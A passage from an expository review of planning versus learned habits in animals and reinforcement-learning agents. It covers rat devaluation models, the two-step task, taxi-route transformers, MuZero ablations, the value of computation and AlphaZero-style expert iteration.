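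Q(s, a) = Q_tree(s, a) if the tree's estimate has the smaller variance, and Q_cache(s, a) otherwise

Early in training, the tree's estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. When the rat learns something about the magazine, the tree can immediately use it to evaluate the lever, while the cache passes values back one step at a time. But Daw and colleagues assume that every step of search adds some error, since a brain can't search a large tree exactly. They also assume that the task may change, so old evidence gradually loses relevance and neither system's estimates ever become fully certain.

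Together, these assumptions reproduce the pattern in the experiments:

| Training and action | Does devaluation reduce the action? | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training, lever press | Yes | The cache has too little experience |
| Extensive training, lever press for one food | No | The cache is now reliable, and the tree has to search an extra step |
| Extensive training, two actions for two foods | Yes | Experience is spread over more actions, so the cache stays uncertain |
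| Extensive training, entering the magazine | Yes | Food is one step away, so the tree adds little error |

The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others. In the experiment Daw and colleagues use, the effect was statistically significant only when the control rats were pooled with two groups that had brain damage. The model is also meant to match the general pattern, not the exact response rates. Its switch to habit depends on the assumed search error, which nobody had measured in these rats.

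In the model, the cache's uncertainty comes from past experience of pressing the lever, so devaluing the pellets doesn't increase it. A heavily trained rat therefore keeps pressing even though its tree system has already computed that pressing is pointless. Planning helps only if the agent uses the result, and a sudden change may not give the agent any signal that its habit has become unreliable.

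### The two-step task

Researchers have also looked for the same two systems in people. One test is the two-step task, which Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, call perhaps the most influential experiment of its kind. A participant chooses between two options, X and Y. X usually leads to one pair of options and Y to another, but occasionally each leads to the other's pair. The participant then chooses from that pair and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

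The informative trials are those where someone chooses X, lands by chance on the pair that usually follows Y, and wins. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions becomes more likely to choose X again, whereas one that uses a model of the task switches to Y, because Y more often leads to the winning pair. In the original study, people's choices showed a mix of both patterns.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two criticisms. Some researchers argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce the pattern that looks model-based. For example, a table with eight entries could cover every combination of the last first-stage choice, the type of transition and whether the participant won. One entry would be "after choosing X, a rare transition and a win, choose Y", and following it would require no predictions. Other researchers argue that people who misunderstand the task may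 plan with a wrong model of it and so look model-free.

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people may do model-based computations at the moment of choice, when they receive a reward, or while resting between trials. Someone who works out, as soon as the money appears, that Y is now better has done background planning. So people's choices alone can show that they have learned something about the task's structure, but not that they plan when choosing.

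### Taxi routes and forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested sequence models on a similar road network, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. Because the destination is part of the input, the trained network resembles the 20-entry table more than the original table.

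When the network trained on shortest routes was tested on pairs of origin and destination that had not appeared in its training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. This is evidence that learned policies can handle new goals.

Vafa and colleagues then replaced each of the network's turns, with a fixed probability, by a random legal turn. They always left a route to the destination. Without interference, 99% of the routes were valid. The figure fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, 8% at 10%, and zero at 50%. The training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so a 1% rate would disturb roughly a third of journeys at least once. The number of failures at that rate is about what one would expect if a single disturbance often ruined the journey.

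No streets were closed in this test. The map stayed the same, so a complete table of directions to each destination would have handled every detour by looking up the taxi's new position. The network trained on shortest routes had little practice with such positions, so its failure resembles the missing entry for C more than the closure of A–G.

More varied training helped greatly. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes in 97% of cases when half the turns were random, and in 74% when three-quarters were. It was larger than the shortest-route network and had more training data, but size can't explain the whole difference. An equally large network, trained on routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, also failed completely when half the turns were random. None of these experiments compared a stored policy with a planner that had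 learned its map from the same data, so they show how a learned policy can fail, but not that planning was the only remedy.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the network trained on random walks was far from recovering the true map. The map they reconstructed from the routes it generated had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree about the cause. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a later study of the same network, they found a highly accurate map in its internal activity. From this activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found that the network uses its internal record of the taxi's position. When they changed that record to a different intersection, one move from the destination, the network chose the right turn for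 the false position in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in how the network tracks the taxi's position. The network's internal patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When the taxi is still far from its destination on a long journey, which is very rare in training, the pattern for its true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the taxi's actual position. Beckmann and colleagues tried a correction on a harder detour test, which forced the taxi to take its least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time. Artificially strengthening the correct pattern raised success from 63% to 72%. Position errors therefore explain some of the failures, but more than a quarter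 of the journeys still failed after the correction.

The study also identified two mechanisms the network uses to choose a turn. One favours legal turns at the current intersection, and the other favours turns towards the destination. Neither compares complete routes, but heading roughly the right way is enough for most journeys in Manhattan. So an accurate map alone doesn't satisfy premise 3, which also requires a planner.

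The networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes had much poorer internal maps and almost never passed the harder detour test. But a better map didn't always help much with navigation. Training a smaller random-walk network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised one measure of how well it represented streets from 82% to 95%, but its detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

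### Prey in open and cluttered habitats

A predator makes planning useful even on a map that never changes. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal trying to reach safety while a predator chased it. The prey's starting point and destination were fixed, but the predator could start anywhere. Prey that planned simulated up to 5,000 future states before each move, enough to look about six moves ahead. Prey that relied on habit chose from escape routes that had worked before, favoring those that had earned more reward, and followed the chosen route to the end.

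Planning had a clear advantage over stored heuristics only at medium levels of clutter, where open areas lay next to closed ones, as in a savanna. There the best move depended on where the predator was, and the planning prey used obstacles to hide or to lure the predator away. The two strategies did about equally well in open habitats, because the successful escapes were all much alike and mostly followed the edges, and in very cluttered habitats, which left few routes to choose from.

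Planning also depended on how far the prey could see. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's sight in the habitats with the most varied escapes, planning did no better than habit had with long sight. They suggest that the move from water to land, which increased the range of vertebrate vision about a hundredfold, may have favoured the evolution of planning. The simulation makes this plausible but can't show that it happened.

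The comparison is also unfair to stored policies in general. The habit-based prey ignored the predator once it had chosen a route, but a table with a move for each combination of prey and predator positions could have reacted without any search. The planner also had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior, which a real animal would have to learn. So the study doesn't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of reacting to the predator.

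Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that followed a habit in poorly connected areas and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones. It survived about as often as the prey that planned all the time. An agent can therefore avoid much of the computation that planning requires if it can easily recognise the places where planning matters.

### Is "precisely" the right word?

Some changes defeat both planning and stored heuristics. If nobody tells the planner at S that A–G is closed, it goes to A like the table-follower. It can then replan and return through S and B, but the whole trip costs 6 instead of 4. If a new road with a cost of 1 opens from S straight to G, neither traveller takes it until they know about it. Kuperwajs and colleagues write that a model-based system can find good actions even from states it has never met, but this holds only if its model is right about those states.

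Heuristics can also succeed in new situations. Chapman's Blockhead handled arrangements of blocks that nobody had prepared it for, and the taxi networks found routes between new pairs of places. *AICON*, a robot control method, even solves multi-step puzzles for new goals without looking ahead. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Tower of London, a clinical test in which people move coloured beads between three pegs to match a target arrangement. AICON contains the rules for which beads can move and where. At each step, it makes the available move that it calculates would most reduce the mismatch with the target, either directly or by clearing the way for another bead.

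Migacev and colleagues compared how well AICON and a planner predicted which of 24 puzzles people would find hard. The planner did as well as AICON or better for 155 healthy people. AICON did better for patients with Parkinson's disease, stroke or mild cognitive impairment, although the difference was not statistically significant for mild cognitive impairment. This fits the idea that people rely more on reactive methods when they find planning difficult. However, the planner was a simple breadth-first search, and the paper cites earlier work in which such searches described human behaviour poorly, so a more realistic planner might have narrowed the gap. AICON also tends to fail when its subgoals conflict, as when putting one block in place gets in the way of another, and these are the cases where looking a few moves ahead is most useful.

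Planning can help in familiar situations too. In the model by Daw and colleagues, it is most useful early in training, when the rat has seen every part of the task but hasn't practised enough to have reliable stored values. The simulated prey knew its habitat completely and still benefited from planning. The robots that Dong and colleagues studied also scored higher with a short planner on the tasks they had trained on. In each case, the agent could get more from its model than its stored policy had captured. An agent may still ignore what its planning finds, as heavily trained rats seem to do and as some chess networks do when a learned preference for a move outweighs their look-ahead.

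## When does planning fail or cost more than it gains?

Planning can leave an agent worse off than its stored policy would, because planning takes time and the model's predictions can be wrong at each step of a long plan. Comparing many plans also favours the ones whose value the planner overestimates.

### Errors that grow with the plan

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time. If its errors at different steps are independent, it gets five steps in a row right 77% of the time, but 20 steps only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get 20 steps right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% accurate at each step.

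Real errors are rarely independent. After one wrong prediction, the model continues from a state that may never occur in reality, so its next prediction may be worse. But many errors don't matter. A traveller who predicts the wrong weather at A may still choose the right road.

Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, cite earlier work in which accumulated errors made long-term planning ineffective even in small problems. When they used a learned model to estimate how well strategies would do against each other in a game, errors again accumulated and made the estimates quite inaccurate.

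A planner can limit the damage from errors in its learned model by planning fewer steps ahead. Alver and Precup tested planners that ran a learned model forward for 1, 5 or 15 steps in small grid worlds, and performance fell slightly as the number of steps rose. But a planner that stops early depends more on its stored values, which may also be wrong.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are each worth 10 points, and its estimate for each is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of them is 12. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will nearly always choose one that it overestimates by 2 points.

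This does no harm while the plans are equally good. But the planner might also consider ten unfamiliar plans worth only 5 points each, with estimates equally likely to be −5, 5 or 15. Although these estimates are also right on average, there is a 98% chance that at least one is 15, and the planner then chooses a bad plan over all the good ones. With only one unfamiliar plan, this would happen a third of the time, so considering more plans can make the choice worse.

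A learned model can also contain a shortcut that doesn't exist in the real environment, which a planner will favour because it looks so easy. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning* points out that trying the shortcut gives the agent the experience it needs to correct the model. That is fine if a failed attempt does little harm. Zhao studied agents that aim for states proposed by a generative model, and found that most will pursue even states that are impossible to reach. Training a separate evaluator to reject such targets improved several kinds of planning agents.

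### Thinking while the world moves

A plan can be out of date by the time the agent finishes making it. A driver at 100 km/h who spends 30 seconds comparing two exits travels more than 800 metres and may pass both, though the comparison may have been correct when it began. Even when nothing changes, stopping to think makes the agent reach its goal later.

*Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (2013) defines the best thinking time as the one that maximizes the value of the best decision the agent could reach in that time, minus the loss from the delay. The agent may therefore do best to stop well before it has found the best plan.

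### What planning contributed to MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured the benefits of planning by removing or changing parts of the MuZero agent. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, the agent's model predicts only the aspects of the future relevant to planning, such as rewards.

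Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation follows a path through the model until it reaches an untried action, then adds the predicted next state to a search tree. MuZero uses the estimated value of that state to update its estimates for the actions that led there. A learned policy, called the *policy prior*, steers the simulations towards actions it rates as likely. MuZero then chooses its move based on how often the simulations tried each option.

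MuZero uses this search to choose actions at test time, but also in two ways during training. It trains the policy prior to match the search results, and it uses the search to choose which actions to try, which determines the experience it learns from. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off:

| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step look-ahead for training only) | 46.7% |
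| Training the policy prior | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%. The medians cover eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

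Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Searching at test time helped only a little in most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a control task. The trained policy had already learned to imitate the search, so the small gain doesn't show that planning would add little to a policy trained another way.

Extra search at test time could lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual 10 to 50. They suggest accumulated model errors may be responsible. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points.

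With a search tree only two steps deep during training, the agents still learned reasonably good policies, even for Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees helped in those two tasks and in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but they hurt in Minipacman, a simplified version of that game. More simulations during training generally helped, but too many lowered performance in many tasks.

The clearest failure came from replacing MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without guidance from the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the agent used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of search let the agent try each action once and take the one with the highest estimated value. The agent did much worse this way than by following the policy prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues think the value estimates are less accurate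 for actions that the policy rarely takes. If so, this is a real case of the problem with unfamiliar plans in the example above, although they did not measure how often the errors were overestimates.

### Can search make up for a policy that doesn't generalise?

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, then fell at 3,125 simulations per move.

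A correct model is therefore not always enough for a planner to handle new situations. The simulator was correct, but the search could not follow every path to its end, so it still depended on a policy prior and value estimates learned from the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning won't generalise well unless these components do, and that if they do, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model. That conclusion seems too strong for problems small enough to search completely, such as the road network. They also studied only one kind of agent, mostly in deterministic tasks.

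### A learned model or stored experience?

In *experience replay*, an agent also learns without a learned model, by storing its past experience and training on it repeatedly. This resembles the traveller's evening replay of roads, but the agent can use only steps it has actually taken.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning* compares learning from steps simulated by a learned model with learning from replayed steps that the agent has stored. If the model reproduces every stored step perfectly and the agent simulates only those steps, the agent learns exactly what it would from replay. If the model is imperfect, the agent should generally do no better than with replay, and it needs more computation to generate the steps.

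The paper tests this on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, an agent that learned its policy entirely inside a learned model, used 102,400 real interactions per game (about two hours of play) and 15.2 million simulated ones. Rainbow DQN, which uses replay, had done worse in an earlier comparison, but with settings suited to small amounts of data, it matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions. After 100,000 interactions and only 3.2 million replayed steps, its score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it did better in 17 of the 26 games.

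Simulated experience can also make learning unstable. Suppose an agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, where w is a single learned number. There are no rewards, so w should be 0. If w is 1 and the agent simulates a move from state 1 to state 2 with a discount factor of 0.99, the new target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Raising w towards this target also raises the estimate for state 2, so the next target is even higher. If the agent rarely updates state 2 directly, w can grow without limit. This can happen even with a correct model, because the instability comes from a mismatch between the states the agent updates and the states the model leads to. The paper proves that evenly sampled replay avoids this in a simple linear setting.

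A model has a clearer advantage over replay when the agent must choose its next action. The current state may not be in memory, and even if it is, replay includes only what followed the action taken last time. In a small four-room grid world, an agent that searched forward with a learned model before acting reached its goals in fewer steps as the search got deeper. The agent updated its stored values only from real experience, so a bad plan could lead to a detour without adding errors to those values.

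### Planning now or planning in the background

Alver and Precup compared decision-time planning with background planning. In their simple version, the decision-time planner improved its existing policy once, while the background planner kept improving its stored values until they were the best possible according to the model.

Background planning does at least as well as decision-time planning if the model ranks the two resulting policies correctly, but no better if the model ranks them the wrong way round, because the policy that looks better in the model is then worse in reality. Alver and Precup confirmed this in a grid world by giving both planners models with the goal in the wrong place and gradually moving the goal to the right one.

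With neural networks and a more thorough decision-time search, however, decision-time planning matched or beat background planning, because simulated experience slowed the background planner's learning or kept it from ever performing well. Decision-time planning also did significantly better on new test tasks, where it could still improve on what it had learned in training.

Alver and Precup's result doesn't contradict the weak generalisation that Hamrick and colleagues found, since beating background planning on small grids is easier than matching an agent trained on the test task. Alver and Precup also compared only rewards and left real-time performance for later work, so a planner that takes longer to choose each action could earn more reward in their comparison and still be too slow for a robot.

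### How much planning per step?

Even with a perfect model, an agent can spend too long planning. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) trained a version of AlphaZero on three control tasks with a fixed total time for planning, learning and acting, so more planning at each step meant fewer steps and less training data.

Eight simulations per step worked best for balancing a pole, and 32 worked best for both driving a car up a hill and steering a car to a ball. In the steering task, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per step, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 16, its policy settled into worse behaviour early, probably because the search results it learned from were too unstable. With 128, the agent was still learning when time ran out.

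Moerland and colleagues ran each configuration only three times and used nearly the same settings for every planning budget, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. The experiment also concerns planning during training, when spending longer on one move leaves less time to learn from others. Still, it shows that planning can take too much time even when the model has no errors. The researchers suggest adjusting the budget from step to step, which requires a way to tell when more planning is worth the time.

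### The value of a computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for this in the early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their *value of computation*, where c is a computation and b is what the agent currently believes:

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of thinking

The improvement from a computation c and its cost both include any further thinking that would be worthwhile after c. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

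Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which takes 10 minutes, or a back road, which is equally likely to take 4 minutes or 20. The back road takes 12 minutes on average, so without checking a map the driver takes the motorway. A map would show how long the back road takes today. Half the time the driver would switch and save 6 minutes, and otherwise would save nothing, so the expected improvement is 3 minutes. If checking takes 1 minute, its value is 3 − 1 = 2 minutes. If it takes 4 minutes, its value is 3 − 4 = −1 minute, and the driver should take the motorway without checking.

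Now suppose the back road takes either 11 or 13 minutes. The driver is still uncertain but would choose the same road either way, so checking wastes time. A computation is worth doing only if it might change what the agent does and the change would matter enough to justify the resources it uses.

Calculating the value of a computation exactly is usually impractical, because it depends on all the thinking that might follow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the common shortcut of assuming that the agent will act immediately after the next computation. This can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose each half of the back road takes either 4 or 8 minutes, with equal probability, and checking one half takes 6 seconds. If the first half takes 4 minutes, the expected total is 10, the same as the motorway, so one check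 alone can't improve the decision. But if both halves take 4 minutes, which happens a quarter of the time, the back road saves 2 minutes, so the expected saving is 30 seconds. The driver needs the second check only if the first half is fast, so checking takes 9 seconds on average, and the full value of the first check is 21 seconds.

Deciding whether to think also takes time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that an agent that makes this decision perfectly may often do worse than one that never considers it, because it reaches the same answer after more computation. Considering it to some extent can be better than either. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) says that, in practice, the decision must be easy to compute or the designers must do the work in advance. In the second case, the agent uses a stored policy to decide when to plan.

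### Habits and the price of time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray applied a similar rule to animals in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). In their model, habits are fast, and deliberation is accurate but slow. The animal estimates how much reward it could expect to gain by learning the true values of its actions, and deliberates only if that is more than the reward it would lose by waiting:

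deliberate if expected gain > average reward rate × deliberation time

If a rat usually earns 2 pellets a minute, it gives up 0.1 pellets by deliberating for 3 seconds. Early in training, the rat's habit values are uncertain, so deliberation could easily change its choice and is worth the time. After long training, the values are more certain, so the rat acts from habit. If two actions have nearly equal values, deliberation can stay worthwhile for longer, because even a small correction could change which one looks better.

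Daw and colleagues explained the switch to habit by assuming that search introduces errors. In this account, the rat may instead stop planning even though its plans are accurate, because they no longer improve its choices enough to be worth the delay.

### Planning when the policy is uncertain

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained artificial agents to choose between planning and a fast stored policy, which they call the reactive policy. It consisted of four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, and it often did badly on the other half.

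A second learned policy, the *meta-policy*, decided when to plan. It didn't see the state of the world directly, because it might then fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the reactive policy. Its inputs were the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, an uncertainty score for the reactive policy, and a short history of these. In tasks with continuous actions, the score measured how much the four networks disagreed. In tasks with a fixed set of actions, it measured how widely their averaged probabilities were spread:

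u(s) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

The score is 0 if the average gives one action a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it splits the probability equally between two actions.

The meta-policy could take one reactive step or make a short, medium or long plan and carry it out to the end. Each step of action cost 1 unit of time, and each planned step cost another 0.5. Ten reactive steps therefore cost 10, and a ten-step plan cost 15. Labiosa and Hanna trained the meta-policy by reinforcement learning to reach the goal in the least total time:

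| Task | Meta-policy | Always reactive | Best fixed planner | Reactive share of the meta-policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

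The first three columns of numbers show average time costs, so lower is better. The meta-policy had the lowest average in every task, though only narrowly in two. The best fixed plan length differed between tasks, and using only short plans worked very poorly for pushing boxes, with an average of 306.1. All the other methods followed a fixed strategy, so the comparison doesn't show that the meta-policy would beat a simple rule such as "plan when uncertainty exceeds 0.5".

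The meta-policy also planned less when planning cost more or when the reactive policy had been trained on more of the tasks. When Labiosa and Hanna added slight random noise to the actions, the reactive share rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly because the meta-policy made fewer long plans. The agent couldn't interrupt a plan, so errors had more time to build up in longer plans.

The experiment accounts for the time planning takes, but the planner had a perfect model and the environment did not change while it planned. With an unreliable model, the meta-policy would also need to detect when the planner is likely to be wrong.

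### When a policy is confidently wrong

An uncertainty score can be low just when planning is most needed, as it is for the heavily trained rat in the model by Daw and colleagues. Using several networks doesn't solve this, because networks that learned from the same examples can easily make the same mistake. If all four networks still confidently choose the road to A after the A–G road has closed, the score is low and the agent doesn't plan.

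Suppose planning takes 2 units of time and always finds the right action, and a wrong action wastes 50 units. Planning is worthwhile if the policy has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If the agent estimates that chance at 1% when it is really 30%, it skips planning, even though planning would save 13 units on average (0.3 × 50 − 2).

A lack of progress towards the goal can provide a second warning. Labiosa and Hanna report that the navigation policy sometimes got stuck on objects, and that the meta-policy seemed to detect this and switch to planning. The history was the most important input in their tests. Removing it raised the average time cost across the five tasks from 24.1 to 43.5, while removing the uncertainty score raised it to 36.8.

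Lack of progress shows up only after the agent has started to go wrong, which may be too late if, for example, it has pushed a box into a corner and can't get it out. If the goal has moved and the agent still measures its distance from the old one, it may seem to be making good progress. An agent could guard against these problems by occasionally planning when its policy seems certain, and by always planning before actions it can't undo. Both precautions would waste some time whenever the policy was right.

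## How do planning and stored policies improve each other?

By planning, an agent can often find a better action than its stored policy would have chosen. The agent can discard this result after acting, or train the policy on it. If the planner uses that policy as a guide, a better policy leads to better plans, which make better training examples. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, starting from random moves.

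### The AlphaZero cycle

The first AlphaGo programs learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it uses one neural network, f, which takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, gives each move a probability and serves as the stored policy. The second, v, estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

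1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search guided by the network and records π, the share of the search that went to each move.
2. It picks a move using these shares. Early in the game it picks at random in proportion to them, for variety, and later it takes the move with the largest share.
3. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. Each position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
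4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The new network then guides the search in later games.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

Silver and colleagues report that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network's probabilities would, so the network improves by copying the search. Game results keep the value estimates tied to winning. While the network is still random, the search probably gets its most useful information from simulations that reach the end of a game, where the rules give the true result.

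AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds running 1,600 simulations before each move. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to other games and called the result AlphaZero. They used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Most of the hardware was therefore running search, and the networks then stored the results.

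### One step of the search

AlphaZero searches in much the same way as MuZero, but with the real rules of the game. For every move a from a position s, it keeps three numbers: the network's prior probability P(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried the move, N(s, a), and the average value of the positions they reached, Q(s, a). At each position in the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

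score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network assigns a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search visits it more often.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves:

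| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.3 × 10 / 31 = 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 10 / 11 = 0.09 | −0.11 |

The next simulation starts with B and continues down the tree to a new position, which the network values at, say, 0.56. B now has 31 visits, and its average rises to (30 × 0.25 + 0.56) / 31 = 0.26.

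If the three averages then stayed the same, B would have about 90% of the visits after 1,600 simulations, A about 9% and C about 1%. The network had given A twice the probability of B. Training on this position pushes its probabilities towards these shares of the visits, so the next search that reaches a similar position will start with B.

The program chooses moves by visit count rather than average value, which gives some protection against the overestimated plans described in the previous section. One lucky evaluation can give a rarely tried move a high average, but the move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

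### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it *expert iteration*. The tree search, a slow "expert", finds strong moves for particular positions. The network, a fast "apprentice", learns to imitate the expert and generalizes to positions the expert never searched. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a person whose intuitions improve through study and then guide later analysis better.

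The experiments tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The results show separately what each half of the cycle contributes.

The first expert was a plain tree search with no network, which played 10,000 simulated games before each move. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 of its moves and then on three more batches of the same size. The final network won 87 of 162 games against this expert without using any search. So for this expert and this small board, imitation stored the search's full playing strength in the weights.

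Next, they put the network inside the search. The guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but the guidance helped far more than the lost speed would have, since doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

The apprentice's strength also depended on what it learned to copy. One network learned only which move the expert chose, and another learned the share of the expert's search visits that went to each move. They failed to predict the expert's choice almost equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Visit shares indicate when two moves are nearly equally good, so training can concentrate on positions where a mistake matters more.

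Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that strengthens the moves played in won games, without using search. Starting from the same network, expert iteration produced stronger networks faster, with little variation between runs. One reason they give is that a search considers several replies to each move, so the network doesn't just learn to beat its current opponent. With further training, their program beat MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. It won 59.3% of games even when MoHex used ten times as many simulations. A newer, stronger version of MoHex was not available for comparison.

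The speed of learning depends on how much better the search (the expert) is than the network (the apprentice), and on how closely the network can copy it. The network has nothing new to learn if the search stops finding improvements, and improvements are lost if the network can't represent or learn them. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which a network stayed well below the search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 moves.

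Search can also improve a policy that doesn't copy it. *Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a look-ahead search to Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on experience simulated by a learned model. The search chooses the agent's actions while it explores, but the policy is trained as before. Across 20 simulated control tasks, the agent generally needed fewer real steps to learn than Dreamer alone. Koul and colleagues had expected this because better actions provide better data for the model, and a better model trains a better policy. However, the search took more computing time, and they ran each task only three times.

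### How much of the strength is in the network?

For the final test of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days. They then let several programs play each other with five seconds per move, and included the network on its own, always playing the move it rated most probable:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
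| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 rating points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings so far apart depend on results against the programs in between. But the network alone, using one pass per move and no search, was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search, older networks and 176 graphics processors.

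So planning at decision time still helped a great deal, even after the weights had stored the results of a lot of planning. This is to be expected, because each improvement in the network also improves the search that the network is trained to match. Go was also one of the two tasks in which Hamrick and colleagues found search at test time crucial.

A good stored policy also lets a program search far less. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. The difference in computation was smaller than the difference in positions examined, because AlphaZero ran a large network on every position, while Stockfish used an evaluation that was built from human-designed features and needed much less computation.

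### Exchanging training for search

If search can improve a weak policy and training can replace some of the search, a designer can choose how to divide computing power between them. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off by training AlphaZero-type agents to play Hex on boards of different sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the main result, which is that an agent's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of its training computation. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same number of points, and this number is the same for every board size. Later work found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

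Jones suggests a simple model that could explain this. Each agent has a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and the agent that picks the better strategy wins. An agent with twice its opponent's computing power would have two-thirds of all the strategies, so it would have the best one, and win, two times out of three.

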